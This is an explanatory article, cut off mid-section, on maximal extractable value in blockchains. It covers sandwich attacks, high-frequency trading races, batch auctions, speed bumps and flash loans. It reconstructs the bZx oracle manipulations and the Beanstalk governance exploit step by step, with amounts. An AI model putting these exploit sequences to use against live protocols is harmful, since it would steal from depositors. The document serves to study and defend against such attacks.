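# What blockchain MEV teaches about public rules that face automated exploiters

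## What is maximal extractable value?

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most profit that anyone can make by deciding which transactions go into a blockchain and in what order. It exists because order affects price. When two people buy the same thing from the same seller, the one whose transaction goes first usually pays less. Traders have used automated programs (bots) to compete for this profit for most of the history of Ethereum, the blockchain covered by most of the research. The bots run day and night under rules that anyone can read, and most of what they do leaves a public record. MEV is therefore an unusually well documented case of what happens to public rules when people use software to exploit them.

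### Blocks, contracts and automated exchanges

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding new transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. For each one, the protocol randomly picks a *proposer* from its validators, who have put down a deposit in Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH), for the right to take part. Until September 2022, *miners* competed for this job with computing power, so older writing refers to miners. In both systems, the party that makes the block chooses which transactions go in it, and the protocol does not dictate their order. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, attributes this freedom to the lack of a single queue, since it is virtually impossible in a decentralised network to give each transaction a precise arrival time that nobody can manipulate.

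Users pay a fee with each transaction, and a higher fee generally gets the transaction processed sooner. The transaction waits in the *mempool*, which is public by default, until it is added to a block. Anyone who runs the network's software can see what a stranger is about to buy, how much of it, and the worst price the stranger will accept.

Most of the trading goes through *smart contracts*, programs on the blockchain that hold money and run as written whenever someone sends them a transaction. Contracts can call one another (this is called composability), so a trader can pack several deals into one transaction. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a contract that buys a token for 2 ETH on one exchange and sells it for 3 ETH on another. If either trade fails, the blockchain undoes both, so the trader can't get stuck with half the deal, which is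 always a risk when trading across two ordinary exchanges.

One kind of contract matters more than the rest for what follows. An *automated market maker* (AMM) holds reserves of two assets, *x* units of one and *y* of the other, and swaps one for the other with anyone who asks. The common design keeps the product of the reserves constant:

$$x \cdot y = k$$

Someone who pays in Δy of the second asset therefore receives

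$$\Delta x = \frac{x \,\Delta y}{y + \Delta y}$$

of the first. For a tiny trade the price is simply y/x. A large purchase gets a worse price than a small one, and every purchase raises the price for whoever comes next. The formula also has no input from the outside world, so the AMM's price stays put until somebody trades, whatever has happened to the price elsewhere.

### The definition

Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write MEV as a maximum:

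$$\text{MEV}(s_0, A) = \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma(A)} \text{profit}(s_0, \sigma)$$

Here s₀ is the current state of the ledger, A is the set of available transactions, and Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A, so transactions can be left out as well as reordered.

The set A should be read broadly, because an extractor can also write new transactions after studying other people's. *A theoretical basis for MEV* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2023) therefore takes the maximum over all sequences that an adversary can build from private knowledge and the mempool combined. Its example is a contract that pays a deposit to whoever reveals a secret. When the rightful owner submits the secret, it becomes readable in the mempool, and the adversary copies it into a transaction with a different signature and gets that one processed first. A definition that only lets the adversary reorder existing transactions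 would not cover this theft.

MEV depends on other users' pending transactions. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2025) illustrates this with a toy contract that accepts deposits and pays its whole balance to whoever brings that balance to 100 tokens. When the contract and the mempool are both empty, the MEV is zero. Once a user's deposit of 1 token is pending, an adversary can let it through, add 99 tokens and collect 100, so the MEV rises to 1 token.

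All of this concerns *potential* value, which nobody can observe. In 2021 Flashbots, a research and software organisation founded in 2020 to deal with MEV, introduced the term *realised* extractable value for what extractors actually capture. Realised value can never exceed the maximum and usually falls short of it, because bots interfere with one another, arrive late, pay fees and overlook opportunities. Extractors also keep finding new strategies. The empirical totals for whole chains below are estimates of realised value.

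### Which kinds help, and which only hurt

*Arbitrage* means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In November 2018 somebody on a small exchange offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Daian and colleagues found the transaction in which a bot bought the token at the normal price and immediately sold it to that buyer. A larger arbitrage business operates between AMMs and centralised exchanges such as Binance, which are companies that match orders on their own servers. This kind of arbitrage carries some risk, because the trader completes the blockchain trade first and must then make the offsetting trade at the exchange before the price moves.

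A borrower leaves collateral with a lending contract, and if its value drops too far, the contract allows outsiders to carry out a *liquidation*. The searcher (a trader whose bots look for MEV) repays part of the debt and takes collateral at a discount (*There Will Be Spam*, 2026).

*Front-running* means seeing a pending transaction and getting one's own in ahead of it. Sometimes the front-runner copies the victim's transaction and takes its profit, as with the secret above. Sometimes the front-runner tries to crowd the victim's transaction out of the block altogether, which is expensive. In a *sandwich attack*, a bot buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it.

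Arbitrage is useful because only trades can bring an AMM's price back in line with the outside market, and liquidation keeps lending contracts solvent. A sandwich just takes money from a user. Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, however, count only arbitrage as benign and group liquidations with the attacks, while ESMA focuses on who holds information or power that ordinary users lack. Even useful arbitrage causes losses for the people who supplied the AMM's reserves, because the pool sells those reserves too cheaply whenever the outside price jumps.

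### A sandwich, worked through

Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth one dollar. The price is 2,000 USDC per ETH, and k is 2 billion. A user spends 100,000 USDC, which raises the pool's USDC balance to 2,100,000 and lowers its ETH balance to 952.38, so the user gets 47.62 ETH.

Now a bot spots the order in the mempool and gets in first with 50,000 USDC.

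| Step | ETH in pool | USDC in pool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.00 | 2,000,000 | |
| Bot spends 50,000 USDC | 975.61 | 2,050,000 | Bot gets 24.39 ETH |
| Victim spends 100,000 USDC | 930.23 | 2,150,000 | Victim gets 45.38 ETH |
| Bot sells its 24.39 ETH | 954.62 | 2,095,068 | Bot gets 54,932 USDC |

The bot gains about 4,930 USDC, and the victim receives 2.24 ETH less than they would have without the bot. The pool ends with 2.24 ETH more and about 4,930 USDC less than it would have after the undisturbed trade. So the victim's missing ether stayed in the pool, and the bot took out its value in USDC.

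The attack worked because the victim set too low a minimum for the swap. Every swap has a minimum output, and the transaction fails if the AMM would deliver less. Since the order went through at 45.38 ETH, the victim must have accepted a possible result 4.7 per cent below the original quote. If the minimum had been 47.14 ETH, 1 per cent below the quote, the order would have failed after the bot's 50,000 USDC purchase, and the bot would have had to sell its ether back for what it had paid, less fees.

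A smaller sandwich would still have fitted under that limit. If the victim's minimum is *m*, the pool ends the attack with at most 1,000 − m ETH, so the bot's profit cannot exceed

$$2{,}100{,}000 - \frac{k}{1{,}000 - m}$$

With a 1 per cent tolerance, that comes to about 1,050 USDC. With a 0.1 per cent tolerance, it is about 105 USDC, out of which the bot must pay for two transactions. The tolerance is, in effect, the amount the user leaves for the bot to take. Bartoletti and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of the best strategy against one pending swap in this type of pool. In their worked example, the attacker leaves the user with exactly the stated minimum.

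Not all users set tight limits, because prices also move between signing and execution for ordinary reasons, and an order with a tight limit then fails even though no one was exploiting it. Traders in meme coins, whose prices are very volatile, tend to set loose limits, and ESMA calls them targets of choice.

### A warning before launch

At least one person foresaw all of this. On 12 August 2014, nearly a year before Ethereum went live, a pseudonymous algorithmic trader called pmcgoohan explained in a Reddit post, "Miners Frontrunning", that a miner could read pending trades and place orders on either side of them, which is the sandwich attack. Mancino and Sevim point out that the miner needed only the ordinary right to fill a block, not a majority of the network's computing power. According to *The History of MEV*, a later thread on the episode, pmcgoohan thought the problem was "fundamental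 to the way ethereum operates", and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, replied with a possible solution.

Ethereum had this problem when it launched in July 2015, but it hardly mattered until decentralised exchanges, which trade through smart contracts, took off from 2018. Before then, there was little on the network worth front-running. In 2019 Daian and colleagues documented arbitrage bots that competed for position in a block by outbidding each other on fees, in what are known as priority gas auctions. They named the general phenomenon "miner extractable value" and warned that enough of it could make rewriting past blocks profitable. "Maximal" replaced "miner" around 2021, by which time it was clear that anyone who controls the order of transactions can extract value, even if they are not a miner.

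### How much money is involved?

Daian and colleagues confirmed a little over $6 million of MEV in 2019, counting only trades that made a guaranteed profit inside a single transaction. A joint factsheet from the EU's banking and securities regulators, EBA and ESMA (2025), puts MEV profits on Ethereum since 2020 at $1.1 billion to $3 billion. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of trades between centralised exchanges and AMMs, identifying 7.2 million of them by 19 large searchers. The newest large study, *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), covers sandwich attacks on six blockchains against users who had some protection from front-running. It finds nearly all of the money on Solana, a faster and cheaper rival to Ethereum.

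| Source | What the figure counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots, cited by ESMA | Everything Ethereum validators received for their blocks | Sept 2022 – June 2024 | about $1.1bn |
| EigenPhi, cited by ESMA | Arbitrage and sandwiches on Ethereum | Dec 2022 – Jan 2025 | $963m revenue, $417m profit |
| Wu and colleagues | Arbitrage between centralised exchanges and Ethereum | Aug 2023 – Mar 2025 | $233.8m |
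| Heimbach and colleagues | 28.0 million sandwiches on Solana | July 2023 – June 2026 | $383.4m gross, $345.2m after fees |

The figures in these rows can't be added into a meaningful total. The Flashbots figure includes tips from ordinary users and leaves out what searchers kept. EigenPhi, a data firm, reports revenue more than twice as large as profit, so a headline figure can double depending on whether the writer uses revenue or profit. On Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues looked mainly at trades that users had sent privately to avoid the mempool, and found 30,607 sandwiches worth $622,358 before fees. Sandwiches on public orders would add to that total.

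The difficulty of detecting MEV is a second source of disagreement. One of the two trades in an exchange arbitrage takes place on a company's private servers, so Wu and colleagues had to infer it from Binance's price records. Theoretical models have not made up for this missing data well. For one large ETH–dollar pool in September 2025, Ladóczki and colleagues compared two models of the same arbitrage. The standard model, in which prices move smoothly, predicted profits of $48 a day, while a version that allows sudden jumps predicted $1,454. Observed MEV of all kinds in that pool was around $2,030 a day.

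Sandwiches, by contrast, are easy to overcount, because a bot that trades constantly in both directions will sometimes enclose a stranger's order by accident. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined such patterns on rollups, chains that process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum, and concluded that most were not genuine attacks. The typical one roughly broke even or lost a little money. Heimbach and colleagues therefore count a bot only if it has at least 100 sandwiches, most of them profitable, and if these make up at least a quarter of its trading.

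Mispricing can also distort MEV estimates. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the Flashbots forum, examined a public dashboard that showed $4.75 million of sandwich profit on Ethereum over 30 days to March 2026. Three attacks accounted for 99 per cent of it. In one of them, a user swapped $1.44 of ether for a nearly worthless token, and the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. Repricing those three attacks lowers the average profit per sandwich from about $76 to under $1.

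That correction changes the picture of Ethereum. Sandwiches there are still frequent, at more than one for every two blocks (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025, *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*). But each attack now seems to earn very little, and most of the money probably comes from exchange arbitrage. Solana looks different, with 28 million sandwiches averaging nearly $14 gross each. Activity there may be cooling. Tips paid through Jito, whose software lets Solana traders pay for placement, came to $19.85 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks. Solana Compass reports half that for the second quarter, on almost the same number of transactions.

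The sums are modest relative to total trading. The Flashbots figure equals about 0.12 per cent of the volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges over the same months. MEV also comes in bursts. ESMA notes that MEV revenue rose by 8,000 per cent within three days in March 2023, when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank briefly knocked USDC off its one-dollar price.

### Why it works as a natural experiment

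Blockchains are rather good settings for natural experiments, in which the conditions a researcher would want to vary happen to vary on their own. The rules are published code, and the ledger keeps every completed trade, so outsiders can check a claim about an attack years later. Anyone can run a bot without a licence. The money is real, so researchers don't have to worry, as they usually do with laboratory subjects, that participants aren't trying very hard.

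Bots also pursue profits too small to interest most human traders. Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, reports 90 million successful arbitrages on that chain in one year, at an average profit of $1.58. Where there is no public mempool, as on most rollups, searchers have their bots send transactions on the chance that an opportunity exists when they land. Research that Mancino and Sevim cite found that such speculative bots used over half of all computation on two large rollups, Base and Optimism, in early 2025, while paying less than a quarter of the fees.

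Different chains run different rules against largely the same exploiters. The rollups Base and Arbitrum each have a single operator that orders transactions out of public view, yet Heimbach and colleagues found 1,889 sandwiches on Base and none on Arbitrum. A count of zero is weak evidence that Arbitrum's rules are sound, because a rule can go unexploited for years before anyone gets round to exploiting it. Solana launched in March 2020, but the first sandwich in their data there dates from August 2023.

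## What did high-frequency trading already show about races between algorithms?

Trading programs raced each other on stock and futures exchanges years before they did on Ethereum. The firms that run them practise *high-frequency trading* (HFT), using software that reads the market and responds in well under a thousandth of a second. Daian and colleagues took the title *Flash Boys 2.0* from *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's 2014 book about such firms. Economists have studied the stock-market race for longer than they have studied MEV, and for one exchange they have had a record of every failed attempt.

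### The race for a stale quote

Most exchanges run a *continuous limit order book*. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and each offer stands until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The exchange's computer processes incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Market makers post many of the standing offers. These firms quote a buying price and a slightly higher selling price all day and profit from the gap, called the *spread*. Traders call the supply of standing offers *liquidity*.

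Suppose a market maker in New York offers shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $100.02. The price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.10. The market maker sends a cancellation, but every other fast firm has seen the same jump and sends an order to buy at $100.02. If one of those orders arrives before the cancellation, its sender makes 8 cents a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it *latency arbitrage*, latency being the time a trader takes to react. Winning by a microsecond (a millionth of a second) earns as much as winning by a minute, so firms have paid for microwave links between cities and for space on the rooftops of exchanges.

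Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair of assets using millisecond data from 2005 to 2011. The prices of the future and the fund are almost perfectly correlated over a minute, but the correlation nearly vanishes over a millisecond because one of the two has to move first. Each gap is a chance to snipe. The median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed near 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the market's volatility. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year.

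Competition normally wears a profit like this away. Here it only raised the speed needed to collect it, and their explanation is that the exchange's own rules create the prize. Take N equally fast firms, one of which posts quotes while the other N − 1 wait to snipe. When news breaks, all N send a message at once and chance decides which one the exchange handles first. Let π be the expected value of all sniping opportunities over some period. Each sniper then earns π/N. The market maker earns R from ordinary investors through the spread, and loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N. Since any firm can switch roles, both roles must pay the same:

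$$R - \frac{N-1}{N}\,\pi = \frac{\pi}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \pi$$

Investors therefore pay the whole prize through the spread, no matter how many firms compete. Nobody in the model is slow, and doubling everyone's speed doesn't change the equation. But the model leaves out all other costs of making a market, which become important below.

### Counting the races

Ordinary market data records trades and standing offers but not failed attempts to snipe a quote, so researchers could not see the races directly. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses a complete record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The record contains about 2.2 billion messages and covers the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

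They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at practically the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The participants could all be snipers, or a mix of snipers and market makers trying to cancel. Because "the same moment" is imprecise, they tried windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

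Each of the hundred largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up 22 per cent of trading volume, or 44 per cent when measured with the widest time window. The average race was worth about £2, close to what Helius reports for the average arbitrage on Solana. A fifth of the races lost money within a second.

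Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the race wins and 87 per cent of the race losses. They did about 80 per cent of the sniping but had posted only 42 per cent of the quotes that snipers hit, so on balance they took money from everyone else. This complicates the 2015 argument a little, because although the prize would exist even if all firms were equally fast, in practice slower firms bear much of the cost of sniping.

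Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost about half a basis point (0.005 per cent) of the value traded outside them, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They calculate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. Their worldwide estimate for shares, $5 billion a year, is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and their alternative assumptions give figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

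### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges stop handling orders one at a time. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. It then finds the price at which the amount traders want to buy matches the amount they want to sell, and all trades happen at that price. If there are too many orders at that price to fill completely, the exchange fills a fraction of each instead of favouring the earliest.

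In the example above, the market maker would have the rest of the interval to cancel. A rival who is 0.1 milliseconds faster gains only if the news breaks in one particular 0.1-millisecond stretch near the end of the interval, which happens about one time in a thousand. If the market maker misses the deadline, the snipers have to bid against each other in the same auction, so the market maker sells for close to the $100.10 the shares are worth.

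The most direct evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which used batch auctions for years before switching to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better as a result, so long intervals have drawbacks of their own.

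Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones before and after Taiwan's switch to continuous trading. Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders, known as *adverse selection*, rose by 36 per cent, much as the theory predicts. The rest of the spread, which covers equipment, the risk of holding shares, and profit, fell by 11 per cent. Overall, investors' trading costs rose by 5 per cent. In thinly traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out.

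Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. With Hong Kong as the comparison, it reports that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled and that volatility fell by 18 per cent. Citadel Securities is a leading high-frequency market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. Its evidence on costs is also weaker than that of Indriawan and colleagues. It used two-minute volatility as a stand-in for the spread, and the saving it found is at most 0.2 basis points, while they measured an increase of about 1.1. Neither study settles how the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues had in mind would perform, because Taiwan's auctions lasted fifty times as long and the switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic.

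Major exchanges have not adopted it, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes. Several European venues run periodic auctions, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes these as operating beside continuous trading, where the race goes on. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that exchanges have held back because they earn money from volume, and sniping creates volume. Volume in Taiwan rose after the switch.

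### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, a deliberate delay known as a *speed bump*. Its effect depends on which messages are delayed. If all messages wait equally long, they come out in the order they went in, and the same firm wins. If cancellations skip the delay, a market maker who reacts a few microseconds late can still withdraw the quote before the sniper's order gets through.

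| Exchange | Introduced | Delay | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | 2015 | 1–3 milliseconds, at random | Everything except resting orders above a minimum size |
| IEX (US) | 2016 | 350 microseconds | Everything except automatic price updates on certain resting orders |
| NYSE American (US) | 2017 | 350 microseconds | Orders and the exchange's own data feed |
| Eurex (Germany) | 2019 | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Only orders that would trade at once |

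*Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) studied Eurex's delay on options on French shares. Many of these options also trade on a rival exchange, Euronext. Spreads on the shared options fell by 8.5 per cent on Eurex, and fast trading there declined. Spreads also fell by 7.2 per cent on Euronext, which had no delay, although a leading model predicted that snipers would move there and worsen liquidity. For options that traded only on Eurex, fast trading fell but liquidity did not measurably improve. That result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that protecting market makers should narrow spreads whether or not the options also trade elsewhere.

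*Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews the research and concludes that a speed bump usually helps the exchange that installs it, while its effect on the whole market is unclear. The wider effect is hard to measure because IEX had only about 2 per cent of US trading and TSX Alpha changed its fees when it added its delay. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment in which participants spent 20 per cent less on speed when market makers could cancel orders without delay, but no less when everyone had to wait. NYSE (2019) announced that it would drop its own speed bump after about two years, to improve market quality.

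IEX has since won permission to use its design for options trading. A coil of fibre-optic cable delays incoming orders, and when prices on other exchanges start to move, IEX's software updates resting orders before the snipers' orders arrive. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court, arguing among other things that latency arbitrage in options did not exist and that the delay was unfairly discriminatory. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026. In its opinion, excerpted in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), the court put investors' losses to latency arbitrage at more than $5 billion a year, apparently treating as established a number that began as an extrapolation.

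### The case for fast traders

Fast trading firms are often market makers too. A market maker who can update quotes quickly is less exposed to snipers and can offer a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from trading floors to computers has, on the whole, made trading cheaper.

The newest American evidence separates fast trading that supplies liquidity from fast trading that takes it. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model on Nasdaq records that identify HFT firms, then used it to estimate both kinds of activity in 8,314 stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in liquidity-supplying activity is associated with spreads 28 per cent lower, while the same increase in liquidity-taking activity is associated with spreads 38 per cent higher. The association with lower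 spreads grew stronger during the Covid-19 crisis. Ibikunle and colleagues do not present these figures as precise causal effects, but they help to explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a measure that combines the two kinds of activity can link fast trading to either lower or higher spreads.

Market rules affect whether fast traders mainly make markets or take liquidity. In mainland China, investors generally cannot resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes market-making difficult. In *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used unintended delays in the Shenzhen exchange's order data, which arrives late for some stocks when the opening is busy. When the data arrived faster, fast traders mostly took liquidity. Short-term price swings and adverse selection increased, while prices became only modestly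 more accurate.

### What changes on a blockchain

Ethereum's 12-second block looks like a batch, and it is longer than the 5-second auctions that Taiwan gave up in 2020. But the transactions inside a block still execute one after another, and an AMM's price moves with each of them. Ethereum therefore has the discrete time that Budish and colleagues asked for without the single price, and being first is still worth money. (Some designers have proposed AMMs that do clear in batches.)

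An AMM is also an unusually easy target for a sniper because it never cancels a stale quote, whereas a market maker in New York has some chance of cancelling in time. When the outside price moves far enough to cover the fees, the pool's suppliers lose every race.

Snipers on a stock exchange react to public prices. They may guess that a large investor is partway through a purchase, but they cannot read an order on its way to the exchange. Bots watching a public mempool can read pending orders, so even an ordinary buyer who has posted no quote becomes a target for a sandwich attack.

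A bot on Ethereum can buy its place in the block with a higher fee, so much of the money that a trading firm would spend on microwave towers goes instead to whoever orders the transactions. Speed still matters on chains that process transactions in order of arrival. The rollup Arbitrum did this until it began auctioning a head start through a system called Timeboost.

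## How did flash loans remove the need for capital?

A firm that spots mispriced shares on a stock exchange can buy only as many as it can pay for, however fast its software is. On Ethereum, *flash loans* have largely removed this limit. Since January 2020, they have let traders borrow millions of dollars without collateral or a credit check, provided they repay within the same transaction.

Flash loans depend on *atomicity*, the rule that undoes a whole transaction if any step fails. Unlike a bank, a smart contract can undo a loan if the borrower doesn't repay it by the end of the transaction, because the transaction then fails and the ledger stays as it was before the loan.

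### A loan that lasts one transaction

Mandin (2025), in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada paper, sets out the usual sequence:

1. The borrower writes a contract that contains the whole plan, and sends a transaction to start it.
2. The contract requests a sum from a lending pool, which transfers the tokens.
3. The contract carries out the plan, for instance by buying on one exchange and selling on another.
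4. The contract returns the loan, plus any fee.

If the fourth step fails, all the earlier steps fail too. The borrower loses only the network's fee for processing the transaction.

*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an arbitrage from July 2020. A trader borrowed 2.048 million USDC, swapped it for another dollar token in one pool, swapped it back in a second pool and made $16,182. If the prices had moved before the transaction went through, the trader could have let it fail, at a typical cost of a few dollars.

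Aave, a large lending protocol, charged 0.09 per cent for flash loans in 2020, or about $1,840 on a loan of that size. Its rival dYdX charged almost nothing. *Flash Loans* (Qureshi, 2020) argues that competition should push the fee towards zero, because the lender runs no risk of default and, since the loan takes no time, gives up no interest. Some lenders don't even need to have the money. MakerDAO, which issues the dollar token DAI, can create DAI to lend and destroy it on repayment within the same transaction.

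### "This attack would need millions"

A lending contract has to know what a borrower's collateral is worth. Whatever supplies that price is called a *price oracle*, and the simplest oracle is the current price in an AMM. A designer might defend this choice by pointing out how much money it would take to move the price. In a constant-product pool with *y* units of the paying asset, multiplying the price by *m* takes a purchase of

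$$\Delta y = y\,(\sqrt{m} - 1)$$

(before fees). For the pool in the sandwich example, with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, doubling the price of ether takes about 828,000 USDC.

But the buyer can recover most of that money by selling the ether back into the same pool, which moves the price back down the curve. If the pool charges 0.3 per cent per trade, the round trip loses about $3,500. A flash loan at Aave's old rate adds $750 to the cost. An attack that uses $828,000 therefore costs about half a per cent of that, which the attacker can pay out of the proceeds.

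*Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost* (Kou and Shen, 2026) found a similar ratio by rerunning a real exploit on a copy of the blockchain. Moving $255,736 through a pool and back lost $1,096, or 0.43 per cent. In 51 per cent of the 149 price manipulations the paper classified from a public collection of exploits, the attacker pushed the price and exited through the same pool.

Atomicity matters here as much as the loan. If the buyer left the price at double its normal level until the next block, arbitrageurs would sell at that price, and the buyer would be left holding overpriced ether. But nobody else can trade during a single transaction, which Qin and colleagues compare to locking every market involved until the attacker has finished.

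So a safety argument like "this attack would need X million dollars" fails whenever the attack fits inside one transaction. A designer has to ask instead what it would cost in fees to borrow X million, and whether lenders have that much available. The old argument relied on an assumption about how rich users are, which is easy to overlook because it isn't in the code. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that many contracts with no apparent defect under automated testing still depend on fragile economic assumptions.

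### bZx, February 2020

The first well-known victim was bZx, a protocol for lending and for trading with borrowed money. On 15 February 2020 an attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH from dYdX. They deposited 5,500 ETH with Compound, another lending protocol, and borrowed 112 WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. They also deposited 1,300 ETH with bZx to bet against ether at five times leverage. To set up the bet, bZx exchanged 5,638 ETH for WBTC in a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818 ETH. bZx paid 110 ETH per WBTC, three times the market price.

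The attacker then sold the 112 WBTC into the same pool at 61 ETH each and repaid the flash loan. Over the next two days they bought 112 WBTC at normal prices, repaid the Compound loan and recovered the 5,500 ETH. Qin and colleagues put the total profit at 1,194 ETH, or about $350,000. Lenders on bZx lost almost twice as much. The bZx code included a check that would have rejected a position worth less than its debt, but a programming error kept it from running.

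Three days later, a second attack targeted the oracle. bZx valued sUSD, a token worth about a dollar, using prices from Uniswap and another exchange, Kyber. The attacker bought sUSD on both until its price there reached about two and a half times its actual value, then bought far more at the normal price from a third venue, Synthetix.

| Step | ETH held | sUSD held |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow 7,500 ETH by flash loan | 7,500 | 0 |
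| Spend 900 ETH on Uniswap and Kyber, raising the price of sUSD | 6,600 | 156,004 |
| Spend 3,518 ETH at Synthetix at the normal price | 3,082 | 1,099,841 |
| Deposit all the sUSD with bZx and borrow 6,799 ETH against it | 9,881 | 0 |
| Repay the flash loan | 2,381 | 0 |

The deposit was worth about 4,100 ETH at market prices, so the attacker had no reason to reclaim it. The attacker made a profit of about $635,000 and paid a transaction fee of $118.79.

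Neither attacker made close to the maximum profit. Qin and colleagues kept each attacker's sequence of steps but used an optimisation program to choose the amounts, which took 6 milliseconds on average for the first attack and 13 for the second. The first attacker could have made about $829,500 by depositing less with Compound and betting more on bZx. The second could have made about $1.1 million, even with an attack small enough to fit into a block at the time. The first figure is less certain because it comes from a model that ignores trading fees, and Qin and colleagues tested only the flash loan part of that attack on a copy of the blockchain. The program needed the attackers' idea to start from, but it could then choose the best amounts in a tiny fraction of the time between two blocks. This is possible because nobody can interfere partway through and the program can calculate every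 intermediate result in advance.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Borrowed money can buy votes as well as move prices. Many protocols let people vote on code changes in proportion to the tokens they hold or have deposited. Beanstalk, which issued a token pegged to the dollar called Bean, worked this way.

It had two routes for passing a proposal, according to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis* for the bug-bounty company Immunefi. On the ordinary route, voting closed before anyone could carry out the proposal, so money that arrived afterwards had no influence. The emergency route allowed immediate execution of any proposal that was at least a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. The contract counted those votes from whatever people had on deposit at that moment.

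The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves and waited a day. On 17 April 2022 they borrowed more than $1 billion, mostly from Aave, and deposited it with Beanstalk, which gave them over two-thirds of the votes. In the same transaction, they executed the proposal, converted the deposits back and repaid the loans. They did need some money up front, because in gmhacker.eth's reconstruction the attacker has to spend about 70 ETH on Beans to qualify to make a proposal.

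The attacker stole about $77 million of users' assets, according to the development team's statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022). News reports put the figure at $182 million, which Fortune (2022) traces to the security company PeckShield. The higher figure included Beans that the attacker took and the team later destroyed.

Beanstalk gave people a day to read the proposal but required no delay between the vote and its execution, so the attacker could obtain the votes, pass the proposal and carry it out in a single transaction. An outside audit didn't catch the vulnerability because, as The Paypers reported, the auditors had finished before Beanstalk introduced it.

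### Repairs that outlast the loan

Qureshi explains that contracts can't defend themselves by refusing borrowed money. A contract that receives $10 million has no reliable way to check whether the sender owns it, because a borrower can route the money through other contracts first. Lenders are also unlikely to stop offering flash loans, because each lender gains customers by offering them. The workable repairs force the attack to take more than one transaction, so that the loan falls due before the attacker can profit.

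**Averaged prices.** A lending contract can use an AMM's average price over the last half hour, for example, weighting each price by how long it lasted. A price that appears and disappears within one transaction has no weight. To shift the average, an attacker has to leave the distorted price in place between blocks, where arbitrageurs can trade against it and a flash loan can't fund it. Doubling the price for a full 12-second block raises a half-hour average by less than 1 per cent. However, the average lags behind real market moves. If an asset suddenly loses 30 per cent of its value, a half-hour average will have fallen by only 15 per cent after 15 minutes. The contract will then overvalue that collateral by about a fifth, which borrowers can also exploit.

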